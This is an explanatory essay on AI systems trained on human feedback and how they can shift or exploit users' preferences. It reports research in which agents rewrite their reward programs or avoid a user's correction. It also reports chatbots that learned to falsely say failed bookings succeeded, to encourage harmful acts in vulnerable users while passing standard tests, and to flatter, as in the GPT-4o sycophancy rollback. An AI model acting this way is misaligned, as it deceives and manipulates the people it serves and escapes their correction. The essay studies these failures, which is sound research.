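Following a person's current preferences at each step can serve him badly by all the preferences he holds along the way, even though it looks respectful. Derek starts out ambitious, so his assistant encourages him. At the next step he is an unhappy poet, so it stops. He then returns to his ordinary life and his old ambition, and it encourages him again. He spends five of ten steps as a poet. By his ambitious preferences this scores 50, when constant encouragement would have scored 90. By his unhappy preferences it scores −50, when leaving him alone would have scored 0. Even if the assistant takes its later plans into account each time it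 makes a new one, Derek still spends five steps as a poet, because his two sets of preferences are exactly opposed.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of replanning in AI systems whose reward function is a program that the user may correct and the system may be able to alter. A standard system adds up rewards from whatever program is running at each step, so it may gain by rewriting the program. Everitt and colleagues consider two versions of a system that instead evaluates the future by the program running now.

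Like the sophisticated student, a "TI-considering" system (TI stands for time inconsistency) plans for the fact that its later actions will serve a later program. Under certain assumptions, its only possible reason to influence the program is to preserve it. A "TI-ignoring" system, like the naive student, plans as if it will keep serving the current program. It has no reason to protect or change the program.

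They illustrate the difference with a grid in which a system should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial program mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares changes the program directly. The best policies are:

| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard | rewrites the program to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
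| TI-considering | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | passes the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds |

Naivety ruined the student's plan, but here it lets the user fix an error. The example assumes that the user's correction is right, whereas the student may be no wiser on the second evening than on the first. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the program from accidents or to let the user change it.

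Their results also don't carry over easily from programs to people. Both results require that the reward function not directly affect the outside world. A program hidden inside a machine may meet this condition, but a person's preferences usually don't, because she acts on them. If Derek will write only when he wants to, a system that ignores future changes to its own objective can still have a reason to change what he wants.

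### Consistent plans that the person never accepts

A planner can act consistently even when the person affected disagrees at every step, as with the woman who always scores being left alone 5 points above being influenced. In the earlier version of her case, maximising real-time reward meant influencing her at every step except the last. Suppose instead that there is no fixed last step, and the service continues after each step with probability p. Influencing her lowers the reward by 5 points now and raises it by 20 at the next step, if there is one. It therefore increases the expected total whenever 20p is greater than 5, or p is greater than 1/4.

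With p = 0.9, the system influences her at every step. The plan satisfies the Bellman equation, and each time the system recalculates, the result is to continue. She would reject the plan each time. The service lasts ten steps on average, so the plan is 50 points worse than inaction from both of her standpoints.

Rejection doesn't always show that a plan is bad. Ulysses rejected his while the Sirens sang, and a patient may object to every session of a treatment that she is later glad to have had. But in those cases the person accepts the plan at some other time, and this woman never does. Her designers could protect her completely by letting her veto each step. The same veto would give Derek five steps as a poet and five in his ordinary life, because the ambitious Derek would accept the encouragement each time and the poet would refuse it.

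## Experiments with AI systems trained on immediate and on later judgements

The planners in the examples so far have the scores a person would give every step from every standpoint. Developers of real systems have only clicks, ratings and comparisons, each made at a particular moment. When developers collect these judgements, and what people know when they give them, partly determine whose preferences the system serves.

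### Matching training practices to objectives

Carroll and colleagues match common ways of training AI systems to the objectives they most resemble. The clearest match is between real-time reward and recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which usually treat engagement, such as a click, as the reward. The user clicks because of her preferences at the time, so a system that maximises her clicks over many months is maximising the sum of the grid's diagonal. Most recommenders in use, however, maximise only immediate engagement, which is closer to myopic reward.

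The match is less close for language models. The standard method for training them on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

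Whether RLHF resembles final reward or myopic reward depends on what counts as a step. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges the whole response with whatever opinions she has after reading it. If each response is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because developers optimise one response at a time.

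| Training practice | One step | Most similar objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender maximises engagement over months | a recommendation | real-time reward |
| Recommender maximises the next click | a recommendation | myopic reward |
| RLHF on single responses | a token | final reward |
| RLHF on single responses | a response | myopic reward |
| User rates each response, and the system maximises the sum over the conversation | a response | real-time reward |
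| User rates the conversation when it ends | a response | final reward |
| Developers learn a user's preferences once, then train the system over long conversations | a response | initial reward |

Even these matches depend on three assumptions. The system must have enough information to identify someone's frame of mind. People in the same situation and frame of mind must change in the same way. And the training must cover the situations and frames of mind the system will encounter later.

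If these assumptions fail, the reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many frames of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare the result to privileged reward, but with a standpoint that nobody chose and perhaps nobody could hold. The raters may also be paid to judge conversations they took no part in. The system then has a direct incentive to influence the raters, but only an indirect one to influence its users.

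This description still seems broadly right for training on human preferences. In April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues wrote in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most RLHF for language models concerned single-step decisions and that, to their knowledge, developers did not yet widely use preferences over multi-turn conversations. That is one team's impression, but it fits OpenAI's account of its own training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it gives a model a prompt, rates the responses and makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. No single row of the table covers such a mixture.

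### A simulated recommender scored from three standpoints

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained several recommenders and scored each by more than one set of preferences. They used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly. Each simulated user was more likely to choose the kinds of content she preferred. Her preferences drifted towards ones she expected the recommendations to satisfy, though she gave some weight to her existing ones. The researchers made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

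They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They trained two more on a combined objective, which gave equal weight to three scores for the items a user chose. One came from her preferences at the time, another from her initial preferences, and the last from the preferences she would have had if the recommendations had been random. In the terms used here, the long-term version combines real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated trajectories:

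| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Combined objective, one step at a time | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Combined objective, long term | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

The recommender trained on long-term engagement scored best by the preferences its users came to have and worst by the other two standards. The same thing happened to Bob, but here a learning algorithm found the strategy by itself. The long-term version of the combined objective largely prevented this. The researchers call the loss in engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 per cent, which a company would notice.

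A company would also have to estimate these scores, so the researchers trained a second model to infer users' preferences from records of what users had seen and chosen. Its estimates ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but gave the worst one, which was trained on long-term engagement, far too high a score. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, that recommender had an estimated score of 2.05 and a true score of −1.09.

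The researchers wrote the rules by which preferences change in this experiment. They also chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would gain from the change, and they acknowledge that real users may behave differently. The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a recommender to find and exploit a way to make people easier to satisfy, but not how often this is possible in real services.

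### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. Earlier studies had found it in many models and had found some evidence that RLHF contributes to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model directly on its users' approval.

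They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds it was behaving badly in all four of their settings:

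| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like conversation wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | say that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals her opinion | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

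In the booking conversations, the user gives a good rating because she falsely believes she has a ticket. In the therapy and political conversations, she already has the wish or opinion that the chatbot endorses. Her rating is a poor guide to how well the chatbot has served her, but the chatbot didn't need to change her preferences to get it.

The conversations about trying something harmful come closest to Bob's case. A simulated user who goes ahead has a good experience and may then rate the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot can get higher ratings by changing her decision. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. The conversations also ran for at most two turns, so they can't show whether any change in a user would last.

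The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users rate harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from background information and gave them the harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Matching training practices to objectives relied partly on the assumption that a system can tell what frame of mind someone is in. This chatbot did something similar without being given an explicit model of its users' minds.

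Such targeting is hard to detect with general tests. The chatbot trained on a mix of users, 2 per cent of them vulnerable, scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Removing harmful conversations from the training data didn't reliably help. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

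Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps. The training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the long horizons of Theorem 1. They didn't use real users, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct, so there too, false beliefs produced mistaken ratings.

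### The GPT-4o rollback

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In its early assessment, the company said that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour more agreeable responses. But because the company changed several things at once, it's impossible to tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the ratings.

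Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

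Training on long-term satisfaction would help if people eventually tire of flattery, as the clickbait user lost trust in the recommender. But if a year of constant agreement makes someone want a chatbot that always agrees with her, this training rewards that change, as real-time reward did with Bob.

The episode is evidence that people's immediate ratings can favour responses that are bad for them, but it is not evidence of a lasting change in what they want. The company did not report in either account that it had measured users' beliefs or preferences before and after the update, and most users had the update for only a few days.

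### Ratings given after the consequences

Suppose a woman needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping chatbot falsely tells her that a certain model has it. She will probably rate the chatbot highly if she is asked as soon as the conversation ends, but she would rate it much lower after getting the television home.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the likely consequences of a conversation before asking for their judgement. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, z the person's state of mind, and θ her preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect from then on, given how she will act. An immediate rating reflects what they call foresight value:

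$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big]$$

Here b is what she believes about the world after talking to the chatbot. Hindsight value replaces her beliefs with the predictions of a separate model of the world, P_W:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big]$$

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic. This doesn't raise the hindsight value, even if P_W is sometimes wrong, because nothing the chatbot tells her enters P_W. But θ is the same in both formulas, so the method corrects for what she has come to believe while assuming that what she wants stays the same.

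To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues used a larger language model to play the customers, simulate the outcomes and judge the service. One chatbot learned from judgements made right after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after the simulated customer had found out more about the outcome, such as whether a purchase met her requirement.

The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with half using each chatbot. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about the products. They decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

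| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that meets the requirement, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

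People's first ratings of the two chatbots hardly differed, although one served them far better. A company that relied on first ratings would therefore have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, first ratings did not correlate significantly with people's true utility.

Of the experiments here, this one gives the clearest evidence from real people that the timing of a judgement matters. But the second ratings fell because participants discovered that the chatbot had misled them, not because they had come to want something else. The researchers assigned the requirements and kept them fixed. The setting was also simple, since participants chose from a few questions and received prepared answers.

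If preferences did change, the method's effect would depend on whose values were used to judge the outcome. Suppose a rater watches a simulation of Bob's next year, in which he becomes a happy conspiracy theorist. She doesn't become one herself, so she judges what happens to him by values that the system hasn't changed. If she shares the earlier Bob's values, this resembles initial reward with better information, and the system gains nothing by converting him. If the developers instead train on a simulation of the rating Bob would give at the end of the year, they are using final reward. Liang and colleagues didn't need to choose between these versions, because their customers wanted the same thing throughout.

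### Changing how people compare two courses of action

Someone can also reverse her judgement of which of two courses of action is better without changing her preferences or her beliefs about either one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tried to produce such reversals, so that people's answers would better fit the assumptions of the algorithms that learn from those answers.

In one example, a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin it collects and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose it starts six moves from the goal. In one stretch of three moves, it drives directly away from the goal and collects two coins, earning −1 point. In another, it drives three moves towards the goal and earns −3. Someone who adds up the points so far prefers the first stretch. Most RLHF assumes that people judge this way, an assumption called the partial return model.

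Someone might instead judge each stretch by how far it falls short of the best possible play. This is the regret model:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

V* is the highest total available from a state, and Q* is the highest total available after taking a particular action in that state. If the car acts as well as possible after these three moves, its total is 40 for the first stretch and 44 for the second. The regret is therefore 4 for the first and 0 for the second, so someone who judges by regret prefers the second. Both people can value moves, coins and the goal in the same way.

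The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen model. Showing them the relevant totals worked well for partial return and regret, and so did training them to use one model. But in a follow-up, people who applied their training in a new setting failed to conform to one of the models, perhaps because the task was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question also had significant effects, though not for every model in every setting.

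These findings matter for measuring influence, because researchers who ask slightly different questions before and after people use a system may mistake a change in how people made the comparison for a change in preference. They also matter for learning R_θ. Real-time, initial and final reward all add up rewards step by step. If raters judge by regret but the learner assumes that they add up rewards, the learner will get R_θ wrong, whichever standpoint is chosen.

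### The experiment nobody here has run

None of these experiments compared real-time, initial and final reward on people whose preferences the researchers had measured before and after. The recommender study compared several standpoints, but only with simulated users. The shopping study tested real people but assigned them fixed preferences.

In a direct test, researchers would first ask people to score a set of outcomes, including futures in which their own tastes have changed. They would then randomly assign participants to systems trained on different objectives, or to a comparison group with no system or a simple baseline. Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions, worded identically. The researchers would also need to correct any false beliefs the systems had created, because otherwise a deceived participant might look like one whose values had changed. Asking again after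 some weeks without the system would help distinguish lasting changes from passing moods.

Such a test would be expensive, and parts of it might be unethical. Williams and colleagues give both reasons for not trying their chatbots on real users. Researchers could start with preferences where a lasting change would do little damage, such as tastes in music or recipes. But the results might not apply to changes in political beliefs or to addiction, which people worry about most.
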